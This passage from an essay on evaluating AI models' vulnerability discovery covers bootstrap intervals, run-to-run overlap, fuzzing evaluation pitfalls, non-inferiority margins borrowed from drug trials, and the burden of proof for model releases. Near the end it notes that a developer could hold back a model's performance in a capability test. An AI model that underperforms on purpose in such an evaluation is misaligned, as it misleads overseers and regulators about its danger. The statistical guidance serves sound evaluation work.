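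For the whole table, the bootstrap interval is about 0 to 135 for the difference and about 1.0 to 3.5 for the ratio. Treating every bug as independent would give 34 to 86 for the difference and 1.5 to 2.8 for the ratio, making the estimates look far more certain than they are. The bootstrap interval is wide mainly because of refs.sys and ntfs.sys. About 11% of draws contain neither, and in those draws Sol leads by only about 8 bugs on average.

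Pairing narrows the spread of the difference because both models tend to find more bugs in targets that have many. If the team resampled each model's targets separately, the spread would be about 50% larger.

A simple bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow with this few targets and data this lopsided, so the evidence that Sol would beat Opus on other kernel components is weaker than a lower end near zero suggests. The bootstrap also treats the targets as a random sample, but DeepBinary's researchers chose them to cover three ways untrusted input reaches the kernel. Resampling within those three groups would account for that choice, but it would reduce the spread by only about a tenth, because refs.sys and ntfs.sys are in the same group.

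A team that only wants to know which model finds more bugs in these 12 components, as Microsoft might, shouldn't resample targets. The relevant uncertainty is then how much each model's count would change if the same campaigns ran again, which a study with one campaign per model and target can't measure. The separate tool experiments partly measure this for Sol. In three runs with each disassembler, its highest and lowest totals differed by at most 21% of the mean. If Opus varies by a similar amount, chance variation between runs is very unlikely to explain the gap between 116 and 56.

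The same bootstrap works for the ratio of budgets if the team has logged when each finding appeared. For each draw, the team resamples the targets, recomputes both yield curves and reads off the two budgets. If the weaker model never reaches the chosen yield in a draw, the team should keep the draw and record that model's budget as "more than the cap", since dropping such draws would make the weaker model look better than it is.

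### Running the same model twice

In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, each of 24 configurations searched the same code twice. The overlap between two runs, also called the Jaccard index, is:

overlap = findings in both runs ÷ findings in either run

It is 1 if the runs find exactly the same vulnerabilities and 0 if they share none.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | In both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
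| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 82 | 62 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 57 | 0.52 |
| Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 0.46 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77 | 110 | 58 | 0.45 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 | 10 | 6 | 0.35 |

Kimi K3 found 83 vulnerabilities in both runs, but each run found 26 that the other missed. The overlap between runs ranges from 0.35 to 0.83 across configurations. Both extremes come from the models with the fewest findings, where one or two vulnerabilities make a large difference, and the other 22 configurations fall between 0.41 and 0.62. On average, a single run found 68% to 91% of the vulnerabilities its model found across both runs, depending on the configuration.

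The counts can also change enough between runs to reverse a comparison. GPT-5.5 led Opus 5 by 24 vulnerabilities in the first run and trailed by 4 in the second. GLM-5.3-Flash improved by 43% with no change in the model. Two older Opus models were rerun at different reasoning settings and one Qwen model through a different provider, so their variation is not purely due to chance.

Some findings are much more repeatable than others. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran each model configuration five times and compared the findings with those of Snyk's own static analyser. Of the 158 findings that matched the analyser's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, only 22 appeared in all five, while 80 appeared in just one. Many of the unmatched findings may be false, and the benchmark probably exaggerates the instability because it counts reports that name different lines as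 different findings. Even so, a model may look more consistent when tested against a list of known bugs than it would be in an open search.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) likewise found that no model gave consistent results over three repeats, although Gemini came close.

Repeated campaigns and extra targets reduce different kinds of uncertainty. If a study has n targets and runs each model m times on each, the standard error of the average difference per target is:

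standard error = √[(T² + C² ÷ m) ÷ n]

T is the standard deviation of the true difference across targets, and C is the standard deviation of the measured difference across repeats on one target. In DeepBinary, together they come to about 10 bugs, but they can't be separated with only one campaign per cell. Suppose T is 8 and C is 6. With 12 targets and one campaign per cell, the standard error is 2.9 bugs. Running each campaign four times reduces it to 2.5. Using the same number of campaigns to cover 48 targets once each reduces it to 1.4.

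A team with a fixed budget should therefore usually use most of it to test more targets. It still needs some repeats to measure C and interpret the overlap between models. Two runs of each model on every target is a reasonable minimum. If the budget is too small for that, the team can repeat the campaigns on a random subset of targets.

The bootstrap then gets a second stage, in which the team resamples each drawn target's repeated campaigns, separately for each model. Each model's yield should be the average over its runs. Taking the best run rewards luck, and pooling the findings of three runs effectively triples the budget, which is fair only if the other model's findings are also pooled over three runs.

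### The lesson from fuzzing

Fuzzing researchers ran into these problems years earlier. A fuzzer generates its inputs partly at random, so two runs with the same setup can give very different results. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers that proposed new fuzzing methods and found a problem with the experiments in every one.

"Evaluating Fuzz Testing" reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and used more than 50,000 processor hours to compare a popular fuzzer, AFL, with a newer version, AFLFast. In single runs on one program, AFL produced just over 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast about 800. Over 30 runs, the ranking reversed, with medians of about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. Nearly three-fifths of the 32 papers seemed to compare single runs.

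Several of their other results have close parallels in AI vulnerability discovery:

- The leader can change with the budget. On the same program, with different starting inputs, AFL was significantly ahead after 6 hours and behind after 24.
- The leader can depend on the target. AFLFast generally beat AFL on a set of tools for handling program files, but had no statistically significant advantage on two image and video programs. Sol's lead in the disk-image parsers follows the same pattern.
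- Starting conditions matter. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs in one program when it started from an empty file. With a small valid file it found 24, against 23 for AFL.
- Crashes are a poor measure of bugs. AFL's own method of removing duplicates left 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs for one program, and nine patches fixed them all.

Klees and colleagues recommended repeated trials, a statistical test, runs of at least 24 hours and a direct count of bugs. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) restates their advice as 30 trials, a Mann–Whitney U test and the effect size Â₁₂. The test checks whether one fuzzer's runs tend to rank above the other's. Â₁₂ is the chance that a random run of one beats a random run of the other, with ties counting as half. If a new model finds 9, 12 and 15 bugs in three campaigns and an old one finds 8, 9 and 10, the new model wins seven of the nine pairings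 and ties one, so Â₁₂ is 0.83.

Researchers were slow to adopt the advice. None of the studies that *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* lists used 30 trials, and only one reported a standardised effect size.

Thirty repeats are rarely practical for AI agents. Repeating just Sol's and Opus's campaigns thirty times would cost more than $420,000 at DeepBinary's prices. Repeats on a single target also show only which model does better on that target. Pooling campaigns from different targets in a Mann–Whitney test would be the same mistake as treating bugs as independent. Evaluations should still measure the variation between runs and show it next to the result.

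### When two searches find different bugs

In October 2026, Project Zero, Google's security research team, compared a language-model system called BigSleep with a fuzzer called Fuzzilli. Both routinely search new code in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, counted their reports from April to September in three ways:

| Reports counted | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
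|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 45 | 37 |

The system with the higher count changes from each row to the next. BigSleep's total included many configuration problems with little effect on security, while some of Fuzzilli's reports were duplicates that the bug tracker had missed. The last row is the fairest of the three, but a gap of 8 between counts of this size could easily be due to chance. Groß also does not compare costs, because nobody had tuned either system for cost per bug, so the result is not compute-matched.

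Groß estimates the overlap between the vulnerabilities found by Fuzzilli and BigSleep at 25% from the bug tracker and roughly 60% from separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. Groß notes that the bug-tracker method tends to underestimate overlap. Depletion probably explains part of the gap, because Fuzzilli often gets to new code within hours while BigSleep runs once a day. The experiments estimate what each system could find, so their figure is more useful for deciding whether to run both.

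An overlap percentage needs a stated denominator. With counts of 45 and 37, an overlap of 25% means about 16 shared vulnerabilities if it is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities found, but about 9 if it is a share of Fuzzilli's 37.

Groß concludes that fuzzing and language models complement each other, and recommends using both. That is plausible even at 60%, because a fuzzer and a language model search in different ways. The case for using two searches is weaker when both use language models. Cloudflare reports that different models each find a different share of the bugs in a target, but so do two runs of the same model.

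*The History Is the Detector* (2026) compared five configurations, each with its default settings, on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL that contained 64 vulnerabilities fixed in later releases. The best configuration found 33. Adding the findings of the same system with a second model raised the total to 35, and adding those of three other systems raised it to 43. The study suggests treating the systems as an ensemble, but repeat runs of the best configuration might also have found some of the extra ten.

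Echo, a security company, ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three open-source projects, with the same harness, code and validation. The models produced 446 reports, which validation reduced to 121 distinct potential issues (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). Only one of these was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 by just one. An Echo researcher said that asking which model is best at finding vulnerabilities is "the wrong question" because the models' findings were almost entirely different.

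Three identical models could produce the same pattern. Suppose the projects contain 288 issues, and each model has a one-in-six chance of finding any given issue, independently of the others. The expected numbers are:

- Found by exactly one model: 288 × 3 × (1/6) × (5/6)² = 100
- Found by exactly two: 288 × 3 × (1/6)² × (5/6) = 20
- Found by all three: 288 × (1/6)³ = 1.3

Echo's numbers were 100, 20 and 1. These numbers don't prove that the three models have the same strengths. Real issues vary in difficulty, and identical models would tend to agree on the easy ones, so their overlap would usually be higher than in this calculation. Echo's average overlap between two models was about 0.09, far below the 0.35 to 0.83 that Galea Curmi and Wilde measured between two runs of one model, but their study used different code and a different harness. Only repeat runs of each model in Echo's harness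 could show how much of the disagreement was due to chance.

Spending was also unequal, at about $303 for Mythos, $30 for Sol and $22 for GLM. Mythos had the largest number of validated findings overall, but the study can't show how many the other two would have found for $303.

If two searches each have a chance p of finding any given flaw, each will miss a share 1 − p of what the other finds. So if two identical models each find a fifth of the flaws, 80% of each model's findings will appear unique to it. Low yields are common in this field. The seven models in DeepBinary together found only 58 of the 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed in those components over the following nine months.

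*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) shows the effect with real data. The study ran the same system twice on 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, asking it to produce an input that triggers each one. It succeeded on 56 in the first run and 52 in the second. Eleven successes occurred only in the first run and seven only in the second. If the two runs had been labelled as different models, a reader might well have concluded that each model had its own speciality. Further attempts on the remaining failures added only one success, for a total of 64. Retrying helped so little because the system already knew which flaw to look for, whereas an open search can go wrong in many more ways.

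A fair test of whether two models complement each other compares a mixed pair of runs with two runs of the same model:

gain from mixing = findings from A and B together − findings from two runs of A

Suppose model A is better than model B, and every run has the same budget. A finds 50 vulnerabilities in each of two runs, and 25 are the same, so the two runs find 75 in total. B finds 40, including 15 that A's first run also found. Adding B to A's first run therefore also gives 75, which is no better than running A again, even though B found 25 vulnerabilities that A's first run missed.

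DeepBinary allows a rough version of this test. It checked which bugs still crashed a Windows version released nine months later, then merged duplicates across models for those bugs only. One run of each of the seven models had found 70 distinct surviving bugs, while Sol's eleven runs in the tool experiments had found 125. The budgets were similar, at about 252 million output tokens for the seven models and 264 million for Sol, so repeating the best model found many more of these bugs than using a variety of models.

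That comparison favours Sol because some of its runs had better disassemblers and the other six models were weaker, so it doesn't show whether adding only Opus would have beaten another run of Sol. It does show that a single run can miss most of the bugs, since Sol's runs averaged about 29 surviving bugs each, less than a quarter of the 125.

The bugs that several models found also suggest that difficulty varies a great deal. Of the 70 surviving bugs, 54 were found by only one model and the other 16 by an average of 3.5 models each. For 77 of the 110 individual findings of these bugs, another model had already read the same function by the same point in its budget but never reported a bug there. Those models had read the relevant code, so another run might have found some of the bugs they missed.

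Uncertainty matters most when a developer claims that only its new model can find certain vulnerabilities. One failed run by an older model is almost no evidence for that claim, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the older model's chance of success per run is still 95%. The bound falls to 26% after ten runs without a success and to 3% after a hundred. Even a 3% chance may be enough for an attacker who can afford several hundred runs.

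## Testing whether a cheaper or older model is no worse

"Small models can do it too" is a non-inferiority claim, meaning that the small model's yield is at worst slightly below the large one's. Finding no significant difference between the models is weak support for this claim, because a small study can easily miss a large gap. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to choose a margin before running the experiment, then check whether the confidence interval for the difference stays within it.

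Few people who make these claims about AI models seem to set a numerical margin in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 sources that claimed a compressed model, one shrunk to save memory, performs as well as the original. None had set such a margin. Ten gave no number, only words such as "negligible" or "matches", and the other six cited a score they had measured afterwards.

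A difference can also be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the accuracy of Resemble AI's commercial detector of AI-generated speech differed by no more than 2 percentage points between groups of speakers. Accuracy was 1.0 point higher for speakers from the eastern United States than for those from the west, with a 99% interval of 0.3 to 1.7, so the groups differed significantly and still passed the test for equivalence. When the researchers split one set of 2,560 recordings at random, the interval for the difference between the halves ran from −2.7 to +0.8. Because that interval extended beyond the 2-point limit, the two random halves failed the test, which shows that failing to show equivalence isn't evidence of a difference.

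### A trial of shorter antibiotic courses

CAP-IT was a non-inferiority trial of the antibiotic amoxicillin in children with pneumonia who were going home from hospitals in Britain and Ireland. Bielicki, Stöhr and colleagues report it in *Effect of Amoxicillin Dose and Treatment Duration*. The trial randomly assigned 824 children to three or seven days of treatment, and separately to a lower or higher daily dose. The outcome was whether a child needed more antibiotics for a respiratory infection within 28 days. Because shorter treatment means less exposure to the drug, it only had to work about as well as longer treatment, with a margin of 8 percentage points.

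In both groups, 12.5% of the children needed more antibiotics. *Amoxicillin duration and dose for community-acquired pneumonia in children* (Barratt, Bielicki and colleagues, 2021) reports a difference of +0.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval of −3.8 to +3.9. The trial showed non-inferiority because the top of that interval is below the margin of 8 points. The small difference would not have been enough by itself, since a trial of 20 children could have produced it by chance.

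The margin was originally 4 points, when the researchers expected 5% of children to need more antibiotics. After 227 children had enrolled, the rate looked more like 15%, and the trial's monitoring committee recommended doubling the margin. The new margin was stricter in relative terms, because an increase of 8 points on 15% is 53%, while an increase of 4 points on 5% is 80%. The change also kept the trial to a manageable size. Lyttle, Bielicki and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy, safety and impact on antimicrobial resistance of duration and dose*, planned for 800 children with the 8-point margin. The 4-point margin would have required about 3,200, because halving a margin quadruples the sample. The result for duration would have just met the old margin too.

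An overall result can leave the most important cases uncertain. Among children with severe pneumonia, 17.3% of those on the lower dose needed more antibiotics, against 13.5% on the higher dose, and the upper limit for the difference was 10 percentage points. The trial therefore showed neither that the lower dose was good enough for these children nor that it was worse. Similarly, a cheaper model might be no worse across a whole set of targets while its performance on the hardest ones remains unknown.

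### The hypotheses and the decision rule

For vulnerability discovery, let R be the cheaper or older model's mean yield divided by the comparator's, at matched budgets. With a margin of 0.8, the hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: R ≤ 0.8, so the cheap model misses at least a fifth of what the comparator would find.
- Alternative hypothesis: R > 0.8, so any shortfall is smaller than that.

This test starts by assuming that the cheap model is unacceptably worse, whereas a superiority test starts by assuming no difference. The team calculates a 95% interval for R and accepts the no-worse claim only if the lower end is above 0.8. If R is really 0.8, the team will wrongly accept the claim about 2.5% of the time. CAP-IT's 90% interval allowed a 5% chance of the same error.

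| 95% interval for R | Conclusion with a margin of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.86 to 1.17 | The cheap model is no worse |
| 0.72 to 1.26 | The study is inconclusive |
| 0.82 to 0.97 | The cheap model is worse, but by less than the margin |
| 0.55 to 0.76 | The cheap model is worse by more than the margin |
| 1.04 to 1.41 | The cheap model is better |

Suppose the cheap model has 95 confirmed findings and the comparator has 100. If the findings are independent, the calculation is:

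standard error of ln R = √(1/95 + 1/100) = 0.143

95% interval = 0.95 × e^(±1.96 × 0.143) = 0.72 to 1.26

The lower end of the interval is below 0.8, so the study doesn't show that the cheap model is no worse than the comparator. The cheap model might miss more than a quarter of what the comparator finds. If the comparator had 100 findings, the cheap model would need at least 106 to pass. A cheap model exactly as good as the comparator would pass a test of this size only about 35% of the time.

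The study can still report the tightest margin that its data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does instead of testing against one fixed margin. In this study, the data support the claim that the cheap model finds at least 72% as many vulnerabilities as the comparator. A reader who needs only 70% could accept that.

A claim that a model is cheaper and no worse needs evidence for both parts. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) counts a method as more efficient only if it is non-inferior and the 95% interval for its resource savings excludes zero.

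### How many findings it takes

If the two models are truly equal, the number of findings each arm needs for a 90% chance of passing is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln 0.8)² ≈ 422

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 1.28 from the 90% chance of success. The number depends heavily on how good the cheap model really is.

| True value of R | Comparator findings needed |
|---|---|
| 1.10 | 198 |
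| 1.00 | 422 |
| 0.95 | 730 |
| 0.90 | 1,600 |

A stricter margin is expensive. With a margin of 0.9, two equal models would need about 1,900 findings each.

Findings also cluster by target, which makes these numbers too low. If clustering triples the variance, the requirement for two equal models rises from 422 findings per arm to about 1,266. The DeepBinary comparison of GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 showed an even larger increase. Resampling whole targets made the interval for the ratio about twice as wide on a log scale as treating bugs as independent, which means about four times the variance. At Sol's average of almost 10 bugs per campaign, 1,266 findings would take about 131 campaigns and cost roughly $47,000 for one arm.

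Running both models on the same targets recovers some of the lost precision. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives a non-inferiority test that accounts for the correlation between two models' scores on the same clustered data. The paired bootstrap over targets serves the same purpose. The team calculates R in each draw and checks whether the 2.5th percentile of those values is above the margin.

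### Setting the margin from a known effect

Drug regulators tie the margin to how well the comparator is known to work. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines two margins. M1 is the comparator's full effect over a placebo, estimated from earlier trials. If a new drug is worse than the comparator by less than M1, it still has some effect. M2 is the largest loss of effect that doctors would accept, and it can't be larger than M1.

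For example, the FDA evaluated reteplase, a drug for heart attacks, by comparing it with the older drug streptokinase. In pooled trials, streptokinase had reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo, with a lower 95% limit of 2.1. The FDA used the more cautious figure, 2.1, as M1. It judged that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so it set M2 at 1.05 points. The trial of reteplase ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

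A vulnerability study has no placebo, but it can use a weak third arm instead, such as a much older model or a fuzzer run on the same budget. Suppose that in an earlier study on similar targets, the comparator produced 100 findings and a much older model produced 40.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator's advantage over the weak arm | 100 ÷ 40 | 2.5 (95% interval 1.73 to 3.61) |
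| M1, which R must exceed to show that the cheap model beats the weak arm | 1 ÷ 1.73 | 0.58 |
| M2, which R must exceed to show that it keeps half of the advantage | 1 ÷ √1.73 | 0.76 |

The square root appears because halving an advantage on a ratio scale means taking its square root. In the worked example, the lower end for R was 0.72, which is above M1 but below M2. The cheap model is therefore better than the much older one, but it may have lost more than half of the comparator's advantage.

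A software team can also run the weak arm again in the main study and test directly whether the cheap model keeps half of the advantage. If the weak arm again has 40 findings, the halfway point is √(100 × 40), or about 63. The cheap model's 95 findings are 1.50 times that, with a 95% interval of 1.14 to 1.97, so it passes. It failed against M2 because that method combines the pessimistic ends of two intervals. That caution makes sense when the weak arm's results come from an older study, but not when all three arms search the same targets together. But if clustering triples the variance, the interval becomes 0.94 to 2.41 and the model fails this test too. The team has to choose its method in advance, since the same counts can pass one test and fail another.

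Keeping half of the advantage may be the wrong standard when the comparator is extremely good. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues discuss an injection that prevents about 93% of HIV infections. A new drug would have to prevent at least 73% to keep half of that effect, but one that prevented 30% could still be valuable if it were cheaper or easier to take. They propose testing against a fixed minimum effect instead. This matters for judging danger because a freely downloadable model that finds 40% as many vulnerabilities as the best restricted one would fail any reasonable non-inferiority test, yet might find enough to do serious harm.

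A margin can also be based on the smallest improvement that people already care about. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allowed compressed and smaller coding models to fall short by up to 3 percentage points. That margin is less than 5.2 points, the smallest gain it measured from moving to a larger model.

Whether to set the margin as a difference or a ratio needs as much thought as its size. In the test by Müller and colleagues, the detector's accuracy was 98.7% for eastern speakers and 97.7% for western speakers, a difference well within the 2-point margin. But its error rate was almost 80% higher for western speakers (2.3% compared with 1.3%). A ratio is usually better for counts of vulnerabilities, because a shortfall of 10 findings is 50% when the comparator finds 20 but only 5% when it finds 200.

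The team should fix the margin before seeing any results. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops a theory for margins that depend on the data, but the theory requires special tests. A team can't run an ordinary test, see that the lower end of the confidence interval is 0.72, and then choose a margin of 0.7. It also can't claim non-inferiority after failing to show superiority, unless it had already set a margin. The FDA says such an unplanned finding is not sufficient.

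### Assay sensitivity

Two models can have the same yield because both are good or because the test can't distinguish good models from bad ones. A test has assay sensitivity if it can show a difference when one exists. Without it, a small gap between the models isn't evidence that the cheaper or older one is no worse. According to the FDA, even well-designed trials of antidepressants and painkillers often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo, so a non-inferiority trial of these drugs may be uninformative.

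CAP-IT illustrates the concern. Earlier research had implicated bacteria in only about a third of pneumonia cases among hospitalised children under five, and antibiotics don't cure viral infections, so many of the children might have recovered equally well on three days of amoxicillin, seven days or none. The trial couldn't test this directly because every arm received antibiotics. Its planned analysis of severe cases was partly a check on this problem, so the inconclusive result for dose in that group matters.

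A vulnerability test loses its sensitivity when every model finds every flaw or no model finds any, because it can't show which model is better. All eight models found the flaw in AISLE's isolated FreeBSD function, so that test was saturated. If the targets are too hard or too depleted for any model to find a flaw, all the yields are zero. In both cases the weak arm does as well as the strong ones, which reveals the problem.

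DeepBinary shows that a sensitive test can still be too small. Outside the three disk-image parsers, Sol and Opus each found 17 bugs, while Grok 4.7 found only 6 on the same nine targets, so the test had some ability to distinguish strong models from weaker ones. But even if the bugs are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of Sol's count to Opus's runs from about 0.5 to 2.0, so the equal counts are far from showing that either model is no worse than the other.

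### Constancy and comparator drift

A margin based on earlier studies is valid only if the comparator still works as well as it did in those studies, which drug researchers call the constancy assumption. It can fail because patients or other treatments have changed. For example, deaths among heart-attack patients on placebo had been falling, so even if streptokinase still prevented the same share of deaths, it would save fewer lives per hundred patients. The FDA therefore switched to margins expressed as ratios for later drugs of this kind.

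Software changes faster than medicine, so the comparator's advantage over the weak arm may not stay constant. Suppose earlier scans have removed many of the bugs that only the comparator could find, and its advantage has fallen from 2.5 to 1.5 by the time of the main study. A model no better than the weak arm would then have a ratio of 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, so ruling out a ratio of 0.58 would no longer show that the cheap model beats the weak arm. New safeguards or an unannounced update to the comparator could have the same effect. Running the weak arm in the main study removes the need to assume that the advantage has stayed constant.

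Performance can drift downward over a series of studies even if each study is sound. Suppose each new budget model finds 90% as many vulnerabilities as the one it replaces. With enough findings, every replacement passes a test with a margin of 0.8, but the third replacement finds only 73% as many as the original model, and the fifth finds 59%. Drug researchers call this biocreep. The remedy is to include the original comparator, or the best model available, in every test.

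### How carelessness helps the claim

The FDA warns that sloppy work biases a trial towards a finding of non-inferiority and that researchers usually can't correct for it afterwards. Carelessness can therefore help researchers who hope for that finding. In a superiority study, it tends to hide a real improvement, so researchers who hope to show one have a reason to be careful.

Three kinds of carelessness matter most for vulnerability discovery:

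- Low budgets. A stronger model may need time to pull ahead, as Sol did against Grok.
- Saturated tests. Suppose a program contains 20 easy bugs that both models always find and 20 hard ones, of which the comparator finds 10 and the cheap model 5. The ratio is 25 to 30, or 0.83, even though the cheap model finds half as many of the hard bugs.
- Sloppy triage. Suppose the comparator finds 100 real flaws and the cheap model 70. If triagers also accept 60 false reports from each, the counts become 160 and 130, and the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81.

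Not every error has this effect. If triagers overlook a random fifth of the real flaws in both arms, the counts fall to 80 and 56, but the ratio is still 0.70. The error mainly widens the interval, which makes the claim harder to prove. But if the margin is stated as a number of findings, the same error makes the claim easier to prove, because the gap shrinks from 30 to 24.

### Refused and broken runs

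Drug trials usually analyse all patients in the group they were assigned to, even if they stopped taking the drug. This practice, called intention to treat, is cautious when researchers want to show a difference. The FDA warns that it isn't necessarily cautious in a non-inferiority trial, because patients who don't take their assigned treatment make the groups more alike. CAP-IT therefore also analysed only the 693 children who had taken at least 80% of their medicine. The upper limits were 5.1 points for duration and 3.1 for dose, so the conclusion held.

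Refusals can create the same problem. Suppose two models each run 50 campaigns. The comparator refuses 10 of them and finds 4 vulnerabilities in each of the other 40, for a total of 160. The cheaper model never refuses and finds 3 per campaign, for a total of 150. The ratio of the cheaper model's findings to the comparator's is 0.94 if refusals count as zero, and 0.75 per campaign if refused campaigns are excluded. The 0.94 figure suits a customer who will face the same refusals, but a developer could also use it to argue that a dangerous model adds nothing.

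A run that breaks for technical reasons is missing data. The FDA suggests filling in missing data as if the null hypothesis were true, so that the gaps don't favor the claim that the cheaper model is no worse. Suppose the comparator finds 200 vulnerabilities in 50 campaigns, while the cheaper model finds 160 in 40 campaigns and loses the other 10 campaigns to test server crashes.

| Treatment of the 10 broken runs | Cheap model's total | Ratio |
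|---|---|---|
| Leave them out and compare averages | 160 in 40 runs | 1.00 |
| Fill each with 80% of the comparator's average | 192 | 0.96 |
| Count each as zero | 160 | 0.80 |

The middle row follows FDA's suggestion and assumes that the cheap model would have done exactly as badly in the missing runs as the margin allows. Rerunning the campaigns is better still. If that isn't possible, the team should report the result under each treatment. A claim is weak if it holds only when the broken runs are left out.

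### Who should have to prove it

To argue that a new model adds no material danger, a developer has to show that the model's yield isn't much higher than that of models already available. This is a non-inferiority claim in reverse. With a margin of 1.25, the upper end of the interval for new yield divided by old yield has to be below 1.25, which is the same as the lower end of the interval for old divided by new being above 0.8. The developer therefore needs the same evidence to show that its new model is safe to release as a sceptic needs to show that an older model is just as good.

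In the earlier example, the new model had 100 findings and the old one had 95, a ratio of 1.05 with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 1.39. With these counts, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Critics can't prove that the new model is more dangerous, because the interval includes 1, and the developer can't prove that it isn't materially more dangerous, because the interval goes above 1.25.

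The burden of proof also affects what kind of study the developer wants. If critics have the burden, the developer benefits from a small test with a low budget and a poor harness. If the developer has it, a small test can succeed only by luck, so the developer has a reason to pay for a large one. The developer could still gain from holding back the new model's performance in the test, so someone else should check the elicitation and the weak arm.

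For drugs, the company seeking approval bears the burden of proof. When a trial aims to show similarity, US regulations also require its report to assess whether the trial could have detected a difference. The FDA says it is cautious because approving a drug that doesn't work would harm the public. The comparison with AI has limits, because the guidance covers whether a drug works and explicitly excludes whether it is safe. The reasoning still applies to AI, because the developer has the model, the money and the data, while much of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people.

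The main counterargument is that restricting a model also does harm, because defenders who can't use it leave flaws unfixed. Requiring proof that danger hasn't increased at all would also block every release, since no finite study can rule out a tiny increase. These are good reasons to allow a reasonable margin and to count the benefits to defenders when setting it, but they do less to justify moving the burden of proof to critics, who often can't run the new model before its release.

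The margin should be stricter when the decision can't be reversed, just as the FDA generally wants a stricter margin when a treatment's failure would cause irreversible harm. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should therefore have to rule out a smaller increase in danger than one that sells monitored access.

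Drift can also occur here, when each release is compared only with the last. If each release finds 20% more vulnerabilities than the one before, a large enough study would show that every increase is within a margin of 1.25. After four releases, the newest model would find about twice as many as the original, yet each developer could truthfully say that its model added little to what was already available. To detect this, regulators also need to compare each release with a fixed model from before the series began.

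## Judging a published claim when no matched comparison exists

Buyers, maintainers and officials often have only a developer's published figures, with no matched comparison behind them. Five questions help to show how far such figures support a claim about the model:

1. What did the search cost in money, tokens and staff time, and what did the older model's search cost?
2. Which harness did each model run in?
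3. Which software did each model search, and who had already searched it?
4. Who checked the reports, and what did they require?
5. What would the older model have found with the same money, harness, targets and checking?

Developers rarely answer question 5, so readers have to estimate. They can ask how large the other differences would need to be to produce the whole gap. A slightly larger budget could easily explain a 20% increase in findings, but the budget, the harness and the targets would probably all have to differ a lot to explain a twentyfold increase.

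### Project Glasswing

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It judged exploitation and discovery separately because Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and plotted the scores against time. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people had thought the two models were level. Some evaluators had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and on several benchmarks the models scored so close to the maximum that the results could hardly separate them. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement in exploitation. Many of the scores came from the developers' own reports, but each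 benchmark at least uses the same tasks for every model.

Strong models already scored near the maximum on every benchmark Epoch AI found for discovering flaws in source code, so Epoch AI turned to public vulnerability records. At 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, the number of High and Critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

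The rise coincided with both the model's release and up to $100 million in model credits. At the price of Anthropic's OpenBSD search, $100 million would pay for 5,000 such searches. The baseline reflects what the organisations normally did and spent in 2025. Epoch AI therefore raised the possibility that earlier models could have found the same vulnerabilities if someone had paid for the search.

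The change from April to May also shows why these percentages can't measure the model's ability. The organisations had the same model in both months, yet the excess over the baseline almost doubled. Part of the increase probably occurred because vulnerabilities take time to reach the public records. Some organisations may also have needed a few weeks to get their searches running.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the programme, usually finds 5 to 10 bugs a month. It found 75 using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. About 30% of the models' reports were false at first, and the rate fell as the company taught the models about the environment they were searching. The 75 bugs are good evidence that the company's new way of working finds more, but they don't show how much Mythos Preview added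 beyond the other models.

Anthropic's own summary has a similar weakness. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* quotes Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing work for Project Glasswing, as saying that partners had sometimes found twice as many serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks as in a normal year. The severities are estimates. The baseline is normal practice at normal spending, so the doubling combines the effects of a new model, a new harness and a larger budget.

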